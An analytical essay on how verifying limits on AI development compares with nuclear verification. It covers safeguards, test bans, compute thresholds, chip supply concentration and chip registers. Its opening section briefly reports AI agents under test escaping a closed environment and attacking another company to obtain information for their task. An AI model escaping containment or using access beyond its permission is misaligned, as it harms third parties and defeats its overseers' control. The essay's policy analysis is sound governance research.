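# How verifying limits on AI development differs from verifying nuclear disarmament

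## What nuclear verification does, and what an AI limit would require

Verification is how parties to an agreement gain evidence that the others are keeping it. Since the 1950s governments have developed many methods for verifying nuclear agreements, such as accounts of plutonium and uranium, inspections of factories and missile bases, satellite photographs, and networks of seismic stations. Many proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence use these methods as a model. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have pointed to the same agency, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

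Nuclear verification depends on a physical bottleneck. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium (fissile material), and both are scarce and hard to produce. AI has no exact equivalent. The closest candidate is the advanced chip, and how much inspectors of AI could reuse from nuclear inspection depends largely on how well chips can stand in for fissile material.

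The subject moved into diplomacy during 2026. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* recounts how, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to obtain information for their task. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which also argues for such tools. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,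 2026). The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and neither agenda item restricts what a country may build, so the dialogue has not yet produced a limit to verify.

### Four kinds of nuclear verification

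*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes checks within a state from checks between states. Panda and McKeon both come from nuclear weapons policy, and they observe that AI writers who borrow from that field tend to move freely between the two kinds of check.

The IAEA carries out checks within a state. Its safeguards are meant to establish that a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. The state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements, seals and camera records. They try to detect diversion, the secret removal of declared items for a forbidden use, before the state can turn a "significant quantity" (roughly enough for one bomb) into a weapon. Most states under safeguards have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that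 the treaty recognises made no such promise. Two of them, the United States and China, have offered only some of their civilian facilities for inspection, and did so voluntarily.

States check each other's compliance as part of a bargain between rivals that each have the weapons in question. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, contrasts the "trust but verify" approach of US–Soviet arms control with the "never trust, just verify" approach of inspectors who monitor civilian nuclear material. Panda and McKeon stress that verification between states has no standard form. The parties agree on a protocol, and each judges whether the other's observed behaviour fits it.

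One form of nuclear verification is checking agreed numbers of missiles and warheads. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The essay *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. The method worked because missiles are large, have known dimensions and have to leave the factory through a gate.

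Test bans need a different kind of verification because they prohibit an event. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty monitors rock, water and air for explosions and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles. Panda and McKeon class it as entirely remote, at the opposite extreme from the intrusive INF inspections. Remote monitoring was once much weaker. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year for a comprehensive ban and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections to settle the doubt also created opportunities for espionage. Later that year the two governments and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect them from outside, but not underground.

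The last branch, verified dismantlement of warheads, has mostly been confined to laboratory research. The INF Treaty required the destruction of missiles but let the owners keep the warheads' nuclear components. South Africa dismantled its six weapons before inspectors arrived, and the IAEA later reconstructed what had happened. An inspector would need to confirm that the object being dismantled was a real warhead, but the owner could not let the inspector learn its design. Researchers in several countries have therefore worked on instruments with an "information barrier", which measure an object's radiation and display only a yes or a no. AI companies and governments would have a similar worry about what inspectors might learn from access to their models.

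Arms control agreements vary widely in how much checking they involve. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this "verification intensity", because agreements differ in both the number and the depth of their inspection mechanisms. A proposal for "nuclear-style verification" of AI is therefore underspecified unless it names a particular agreement.

The branches are easy to confuse. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, writes that adversaries in the nuclear age needed to verify the number of warheads and to know whether a device "was for a weapon or a power plant". Those were separate jobs, done under separate agreements and mostly in separate countries. An AI deal between the United States and China would be difficult to verify because it would mix the two. As in arms control, the deal would be between rivals who both have the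 technology. But much of what inspectors would have to examine is civilian industry, as in safeguards, and neither country has ever had to accept full safeguards at home.

The same group and Amodo both credit new technology with making nuclear verification possible. Panda and McKeon agree that the available instruments have limited what states could verify, but argue that the main obstacles have been political, both at home and abroad, and expect the same for AI. The 1963 dispute supports both views, because better seismology would have narrowed the disagreement without removing the fear of spies.

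### Making and running an AI model

An AI model of the kind at issue consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and code that applies them. To produce the weights, developers train the model in a data centre filled with AI chips, which are processors built for large-scale arithmetic, connected so that thousands can work on one job. Software feeds the chips an enormous amount of text, and the model predicts each next fragment, or token. The software then compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of repetitions, the model has become good at prediction and has gained many other abilities that good prediction requires.

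Engineers measure this work as compute, the number of arithmetic operations on ordinary decimal numbers (floating-point operations, or FLOP). A common rule of thumb puts the compute of a training run at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. Take a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 50,000 chips finish the run in about five weeks, and 5,000 chips need almost a year. The total is the same in both cases. A developer who wants to avoid attention can therefore trade chips for time, up to a point.

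Running the finished model is called inference. It takes about 2 × N operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same hypothetical model takes around 10^15 FLOP, about one sixty-billionth of the compute used in the training run. Companies still devote huge numbers of chips to inference because they serve so many users. The same chips and buildings can be used for both training and inference, and the two activities overlap. In a later stage of training, developers have the model attempt many tasks, which is inference, and then adjust the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

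Training produces a file. At two bytes per weight, the hypothetical model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The chips that trained it remain in the data centre and can be used for other work.

### Limits that an agreement could impose

Writers on AI agreements have discussed several kinds of limit. A limit can resemble one nuclear agreement in what it forbids and a different one in how anyone would check it.

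A compute threshold sets an amount of compute above which a training run is forbidden or the developer must declare it. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the class with extra duties. The closest nuclear equivalent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons. Seismologists could estimate the size of an explosion from far away, but the estimates were uncertain enough that in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured tests at each other's sites before ratifying the treaty. A training run produces no shock wave from which to estimate its size. Inspectors would have to work from the inside, using records of the chips and what they did, which is much closer to how nuclear safeguards work.

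An agreement might also allow large runs as long as the developer declares them and accepts monitoring. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes the aim as a deal in which each side may use its computers "to do A and B, but not C and D". A uranium enrichment plant under safeguards is similar. Its operator keeps making reactor fuel, and inspectors check that the operator neither enriches the uranium further than declared nor removes any. The data centre also stays in service and capable of the forbidden work, so an inspector gains little from confirming that it exists.

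A pause would prohibit all frontier training for a time. Like a comprehensive nuclear test ban, it would be broken by a single violation, and the verifier would have to show that no prohibited activity had happened anywhere. A pause would be easier to check if data centres shut down, but most proposals would leave inference running, so the sites would still draw power, give off heat and carry network traffic. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the risk consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist. He also called a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it, an obstacle that better verification technology would not remove.

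Limits on deployment govern who may run finished models, on what systems, and for which purposes. They resemble the ceilings on deployed missiles and warheads. Harack (2025), in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, outlines workable approaches to verifying some AI agreements but expects severe political difficulty over the detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive domains such as weapons. Commercial models raise another problem, because a ceiling on deployed missiles depends on the owner knowing where each one is. Nuclear-armed states keep their weapons in military custody, as War on the Rocks points out, whereas AI companies make their money by distributing models quickly and widely.

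### How far the comparison helps

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of this borrowing. Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She added others from their reference lists and ended with 43. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, those that make no recommendations for AI, and those that only argue for extending existing law to applications such as AI-enabled weapons. The 43 works are a good guide to how people use the analogy but not to how many experts accept it, because these rules favour authors who think the nuclear case has something to teach.

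Hatz sorts these works into four problem areas. Some study the first years of nuclear technology, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activity. Others cover international security and strategy, including ways to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. Most of the debate about an "IAEA for AI" and about verification falls in a third group, on institutions and agreements. The remaining works draw lessons for domestic AI safety from the regulation of nuclear power stations.

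Critics and sympathisers name much the same differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Software is intangible and hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states led nuclear weapons development in the 1940s. AI is progressing quickly in an uncertain direction, and governments have no shared view of its danger comparable to the one they had of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

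Hatz accepts the differences but argues that the comparison is useful even without close similarity. Deterrence theory and arms control supply concepts for describing rivalry, even under different conditions. Failures are also instructive. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, which is a warning to anyone drafting an AI agreement that would freeze one country's lead. Statesmen also once seriously considered international control of atomic energy, which makes equally ambitious AI proposals easier to discuss.

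Her argument succeeds for the uses she lists, but inspection is a more demanding use. Seals, material accounts and factory-gate X-rays work because of particular facts about what is being inspected, so anyone who wants to reuse these methods has to show that comparable facts hold for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) attempts this. It examines how verification performed under three types of nuclear agreement, then considers AI development that relies on thousands of chips. According to Hatz's summary, the difficulties might be reduced to levels that nuclear verifiers have handled successfully if efforts concentrate on what can be verified, such as hardware, and if technical and institutional preparation starts early.

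Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, criticized the analogy more harshly in a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The news site Minval published a Russian translation. They object to three ideas borrowed from nuclear policy: a regime like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips; an expert inspectorate like the IAEA; and a revival of Cold War arms control and mutual vulnerability to steady the US–China race. Their objections include most of the differences in Hatz's review. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, adds that AI models can be copied, transferred and adapted.

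Panda and LaRoche's more original criticism is that the analogy makes the nuclear order look more successful than it is, and credits institutions and inspectors with results that came partly from coercion, cost and luck. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland did so largely because of cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after democratic transitions. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and got it. In the Cuban missile crisis, Panda and LaRoche argue, the superpowers came within a decision or two of nuclear war.

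This history bears on verification only indirectly. Sweden's reasons for stopping have no bearing on whether inspectors can measure plutonium accurately, but the history does show that other governments must still decide how to respond when there is good evidence of a violation. Panda also separates the two matters. In his essay with McKeon, he calls verification one of the places where the otherwise troubled analogy offers useful guidance. He and Hatz agree more than their titles suggest, since both reject the nuclear order as a template but think its history is worth studying.

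Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most proliferation crises were about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. States settled it by negotiation, adopting the instruments they could agree on even when these were not the most foolproof. This challenges the claim that nuclear technology had a natural line which AI lacks. AI may lack one partly because nobody has negotiated it yet. However, nuclear negotiators could tie their line to quantities and enrichment levels that an inspector can measure, and it's less clear what the AI equivalent would be.

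In the October 2026 podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Domestic governance also matters for verification. Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors check declarations that each state draws up from its own system of accounting for nuclear material. A government that doesn't know how many advanced chips its companies hold, or where they are, could not make an accurate declaration even if it wanted to.

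## Choosing what to control: advanced chips compared with fissile material

Inspectors have to decide what to count before they can check a declaration. The IAEA counts plutonium and uranium because a government that can account for all of its fissile material has none left over for a bomb. Plutonium and uranium are controlled materials, meaning physical inputs that a verification system tracks because nobody can make the forbidden product without them.

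The most important property of a material chosen for control is that it is indispensable, but four others matter too. Few organisations should be able to produce it, so that inspectors have few places to watch. Inspectors must be able to measure it, or they can't tell when some is missing. Instruments should be able to detect it from outside the place where it is stored, which makes secret stocks riskier to keep. The material should also either last or wear out at a known rate, so that inspectors can work out today's stock from old records.

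### The compute–uranium analogy

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope useful in weapons (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). Mills refine the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants then raise the share of uranium-235. A typical power reactor needs 3.5 to 5 per cent (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*). Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium typically has 90 per cent or more. In AI, factories make chips, and developers use them to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could monitor either.

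Governments and the IAEA already track uranium from the mine onwards using serial numbers, export controls, remote monitoring and inspections. Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking chips in a similar way from the factory to the data centre.

They also point out where the analogy between chips and uranium fails. Uranium is the material that an enrichment plant turns into its product, whereas a chip is equipment that processes data. A single chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that separates uranium isotopes, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

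Inspectors at an enrichment plant can detect secret use of the machines by accounting for the uranium, because running the machines for longer uses more feed and makes more product. They can't check a data centre's chips this way. Developers can copy training data and weights freely, so a secret run leaves no shortfall in any stock.

### Fissile material and chips against the five tests

| Test | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Easier to control |
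|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product is impossible without it | Yes, unless the bomb uses uranium | Yes, unless the bomb uses plutonium | True of frontier training with current methods | Fissile material |
| Few can produce it | Requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant | Requires an enrichment plant | A handful of companies make the most advanced chips | Chips, for now |
| Inspectors can measure it | By mass and isotopes, with some error | By mass and isotopes, with some error | By exact count and known speed | Chips, as far as capacity goes |
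| Instruments can detect it | Radioactive | Weakly radioactive, easier to shield | No distinctive radiation | Fissile material |
| It lasts or wears out predictably | Half-life of 24,000 years (plutonium-239) | Half-life of 700 million years (uranium-235) | Works for years, but newer chips overtake it | Depends on the limit |

A nuclear bomb needs a fast chain reaction, which only a few isotopes can sustain. Every design therefore requires at least one of three fissile materials listed by the IAEA: plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or uranium-233, which reactors can breed from thorium.

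Chips are indispensable only because of how developers currently build models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes basing international institutions on control of chips. He assumes that the largest models will keep improving mainly through more compute, and accepts that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if this trend broke, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to train across scattered sites. The compute needed for a given ability has been falling. A group that obtains a copy of a trained model's weights also avoids the training altogether. This has no real nuclear parallel, because states that obtained bomb designs still had to find the fissile material.

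Chips are easier to measure than nuclear material. Much of the nuclear material in a fuel cycle is powder, liquid or gas, and inspectors have to estimate its mass and composition. Chips are separate objects that manufacturers can number, and each model has a published speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips. Sastry and colleagues rate compute as highly quantifiable for these reasons. But these measurements show only what a set of chips could do. A chip's speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and developers increasingly train with lower-precision numbers, which chips can process faster. An agreement would therefore have to specify which kind of operation it counts.

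Fissile material is easier to detect than chips. Sastry and colleagues note that chips, unlike nuclear material, don't emit radiation that detectors at ports and borders can pick up. An inspector looking for hidden chips would depend more on indirect signs, such as a large site's electricity use.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives another reason why fissile material is easier to control. It accepts that bombs and large models both need finite physical inputs, but sees little similarity beyond that. It argues that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing spent fuel have no peaceful purpose, which draws a clear line between civil and military programmes. This overstates the separation, because some power reactors use reprocessed plutonium, and some research and naval reactors use highly enriched uranium. Still, an inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 per cent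 at a plant declared for 5 per cent can identify a violation from the material itself, whereas a chip that trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one that answered customers' questions.

### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA bases its inspection goals on the significant quantity, which it defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would still have to enrich the material further. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are not critical masses (the smallest amounts that will sustain a chain reaction).

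The IAEA's significant quantities are not the smallest amounts from which anyone could build a bomb, as Moore (2025) stresses in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. A paper on the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's site repeats an argument that the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. Moore explains that the numbers are hard to change because inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. Halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the inspections, and the agency is already short of money.

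A similar figure for chips has to start from a training run that an agreement would restrict. The number of chips needed is

n = C / (r × u × t),

where C is the compute of the run, r is the peak speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed that the developer achieves in practice (the utilisation), and t is the time in seconds. Take a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, which over 90 days comes to about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The run takes about 160,000 chips.

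Other choices of run and deadline give very different answers with the same chips:

| Compute of the run | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 chips | 3,200 chips | 800 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 chips | 32,000 chips | 7,900 chips |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 480,000 chips | 160,000 chips | 40,000 chips |

An AI developer can compensate for having fewer chips by training for longer, whereas a bomb-maker can't make up for a shortage of plutonium by waiting. This has practical limits, because the chips need enough memory and fast enough connections to work together on one model, and a training run that takes years may produce a model that rivals have already surpassed.

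Enrichment is a closer comparison. Turning natural uranium into one significant quantity at weapons grade takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A plant that can perform 5,000 units a year needs a year, and one that can perform 20,000 needs three months. Arms controllers call the shortest time in which a state could produce enough material for one weapon its breakout time. The 160,000 chips correspond to the plant's capacity, and the 25 kilograms correspond to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which stays the same however long the training run takes.

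The number of chips needed also depends on the model. The chip in the example is about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the 5.9 million chips Nvidia will ship in 2026 are equivalent to 23 million H100s. The run needs only about 41,000 Nvidia chips of that average speed, or about 270,000 chips from the mix that China's Huawei is making in 2026.

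Such numbers are within reach of a single company. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. Epoch AI estimates that the chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the site could complete the run in about six months if DeepSeek reached the same utilisation.

Negotiators would have to choose the size of training run as well as the deadline, and again the nuclear number has a firmer basis. In their AI Frontiers essay against the non-proliferation model, Michael C. Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren A. Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. Experts who dispute whether the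 right figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms or 1 are all estimating how much it takes to go from no bomb to one bomb. No such step is known to occur at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer who stopped just short of that threshold would lose very little.

### Who makes the chips

Advanced AI chips depend on several industries, each with very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it outside China.

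According to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for the most advanced classes of chip in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Sastry and colleagues compare this with the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinates controls on nuclear exports. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield uses the same numbers to argue that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material.

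The comparison is sound for equipment, since the goods on that list include parts and machine tools used to build centrifuges, much as ASML's machines are used to make chips. It doesn't show how many countries can make the material itself. Chip production is probably still more concentrated, since more than a dozen countries have enriched uranium and far fewer have a factory that makes advanced AI chips.

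China is the main challenger. Export controls prevent its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, from buying ASML's most advanced machines. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and expects the gap to last until 2030. It estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, or at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The Council on Foreign Relations makes more generous assumptions about Huawei's production but finds similar shares, and projects a fall to 2 per cent in 2027.

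These figures leave out other Chinese designers, as well as Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips. Design is therefore less concentrated than Nvidia's share suggests, but manufacturing is still concentrated because Google and Amazon also rely on TSMC.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese production. It estimates SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. The two estimates are compatible because Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei's output in the near term. Half of the chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026 are a version that probably uses slower memory, and another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay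 around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Demand in China is strong all the same. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). In September the company said its next-generation chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, as City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports. A faster processor will help, but it won't end the memory shortage.

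For verification, the number of chips Huawei makes matters more than its market share. Its 2026 output is small beside Nvidia's but equals more than five times the 160,000 chips in the worked example. Even 1 per cent of Nvidia's output would be enough for that example. Huawei's real margin over the example is narrower, because its software is less mature and half of its chips have memory suited to answering queries rather than training. US chipmakers have also received approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 of their less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). An agreement that monitored only TSMC and its customers would miss enough capacity for a large violation.

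Concentration may also not last long enough to be useful. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that all control through hardware depends on it. Some proposals require new chips with built-in meters that record how much they compute. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such features would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the chips into use would take another four. On the slower schedule, enough would be in use by 2034, well beyond the period for which Epoch AI forecasts that China will lag. Counting chips at the factory doesn't require a new kind of chip, so it could start while there are still few factories.

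### Ageing chips and lasting plutonium

A store of plutonium-239 loses less than 0.2 per cent of its mass to decay in fifty years. Some other isotopes decay faster, such as plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14 years, but inspectors can calculate the change exactly. A bomb made today from plutonium separated in the 1960s would be as destructive as one made from it then. If a state hid some plutonium before its first declaration, inspectors may have to worry about the discrepancy indefinitely.

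Chips fail occasionally, at rates that depend on heat and use, so an inspector has no constant like the half-life of a fissile material to calculate how many should still work. More importantly, better chips replace older ones. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance of the previous generation for the same electrical power, and Huawei has committed to a new generation every year.

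The rapid growth of AI compute can help inspectors. Ansari estimates that the compute used for frontier training runs doubles about every six months. If that continued, a hidden stock of chips that could complete a frontier run today could complete only a sixteenth of one in the same time two years later, so mistakes in the first declaration would matter less every year. Because chip production has grown so fast, recent chips also make up much of the world's capacity, and a system that recorded only new chips would cover a large share of it within a few years. Nuclear inspectors did not have this advantage with stocks of fissile material that governments had built up over decades of secret production.

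But the advantage depends on what the agreement limits. Under a fixed compute threshold, a hidden chip remains a problem for as long as it works, because old chips fall behind the frontier without getting slower. A stock of 160,000 H100s can complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and will still be able to do so in 2030 if the owner keeps it running. A pause that halts progress at the frontier would also stop hidden chips from falling further behind, so they would stay useful to a cheat for longer. Even chips well behind the frontier can be useful. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has half the speed of a four-year-old Nvidia model, yet customers want more than the company can make.

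### Whether AI has an excludable input

An input is excludable if those who have it can keep others from getting it. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI has no excludable input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, whose members supply material for energy and withhold it from states that want weapons. A cartel works only if others can't get the goods elsewhere. They think chips come closest, but that the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary. Export controls also give the excluded country a reason to develop substitutes. If freely available models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states also have less need for the best chips.

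Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset, and the original owner can't take it back. A chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect an unwanted user. Belfield adds that frontier training is becoming so expensive that governments could focus on five to ten companies. His proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would exclude countries from importing the most advanced chips unless they accepted safeguards on AI development.

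The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. China hasn't caught up in chip production, and the analyst Lian Jye Su says that Chinese companies still train their models on advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026). That suggests the chips are hard to replace, but it also means that export controls have failed to keep them from those companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that computers containing the chips were being smuggled. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei hardware, which would be the kind of substitution Horowitz and Kahn predicted.

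Unlike fissile material, chips can also be used remotely. A state has to possess plutonium to build a bomb with it, but a developer can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, so keeping chips from a developer means controlling accounts as well as shipments. Until recently, US rules restricted where a chip went but not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The Korea Times reports that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, and that new US rules in November require overseas data centres serving customers in certain countries to identify the end users.

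Much of this dispute is about export control, but a material has to meet fewer conditions for rivals to verify limits on it. The United States and the Soviet Union both made plutonium, and neither could cut off the other's supply, yet they reached agreements they could check. An AI limit between the United States and China would likewise bind two countries that make chips. Belfield's agreement would fail if outsiders could buy good chips elsewhere. A bilateral limit could survive the loss of the monopoly as long as advanced chips came from a few known factories and inspectors could record the output of each. If China succeeded in chipmaking, inspectors would have more factories to cover, and Beijing's willingness to admit them would matter more than how far SMIC lagged behind TSMC.

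## Counting the declared chips

Under an agreement that limits AI chips, each government would declare how many it has and where they are, and inspectors would check the declaration. The IAEA checks declarations of plutonium and uranium with a routine called material accountancy. Baker adapts this routine to chips in an appendix to his 2023 study of nuclear verification.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

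The state first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites. Operators record what enters, leaves and stays in each part of a facility, and the state passes these accounts to the IAEA. The state also supplies floor plans, which inspectors compare with the building.

Baker argues that a declaration helps even if the government is lying, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as filtering acid. The IAEA noted the contradiction in a report where it concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

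Inspectors then count and weigh the containers of material, take radiation readings and send samples to laboratories. An operator could empty a few containers or take a little from many, so inspectors make quick, rough measurements of a large number and precise measurements of a random sample. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion.

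Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating all this work at every visit. If a seal is intact and the recordings show that nobody touched the container, the last measurement still holds. Inspectors typically return every month, every three months or every year, depending on the material. Most facilities also undergo a full inventory once a year. At a large plant, this can take ten inspectors one to two weeks, and the operator usually has to stop production.

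Where the material is powder, liquid or gas, the accounts almost never balance exactly. Inspectors calculate the difference, which they call material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = B + R − S − E,

where B is the stock at the beginning of the period, R is what the plant received, S is what it shipped or discarded, and E is the stock measured at the end. Every term contains some measurement error, and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Take a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not reliably tell the theft of 8 kilograms from an unlucky set of measurements, so at such plants they depend heavily on cameras, seals and instruments that monitor the process itself.

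Even so, Baker found no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to divert safeguarded material but never did. The serious failures involved undeclared sites, which suggests that the accounts were good enough to discourage cheating at declared ones.

### A register of chips

The IAEA tracks the solid fuel assemblies used in reactors by serial number, which is easier than accounting for nuclear material in powder form. Chips are more like fuel assemblies than powder. Baker imagines an agreement that requires a unique identifier on every advanced AI chip. Governments would report each chip's identifier, specifications and location to an international organisation, along with the machines that make chips. The agreement would allow chips of data-centre quality only in factories,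 data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or on a time-limited journey between them.

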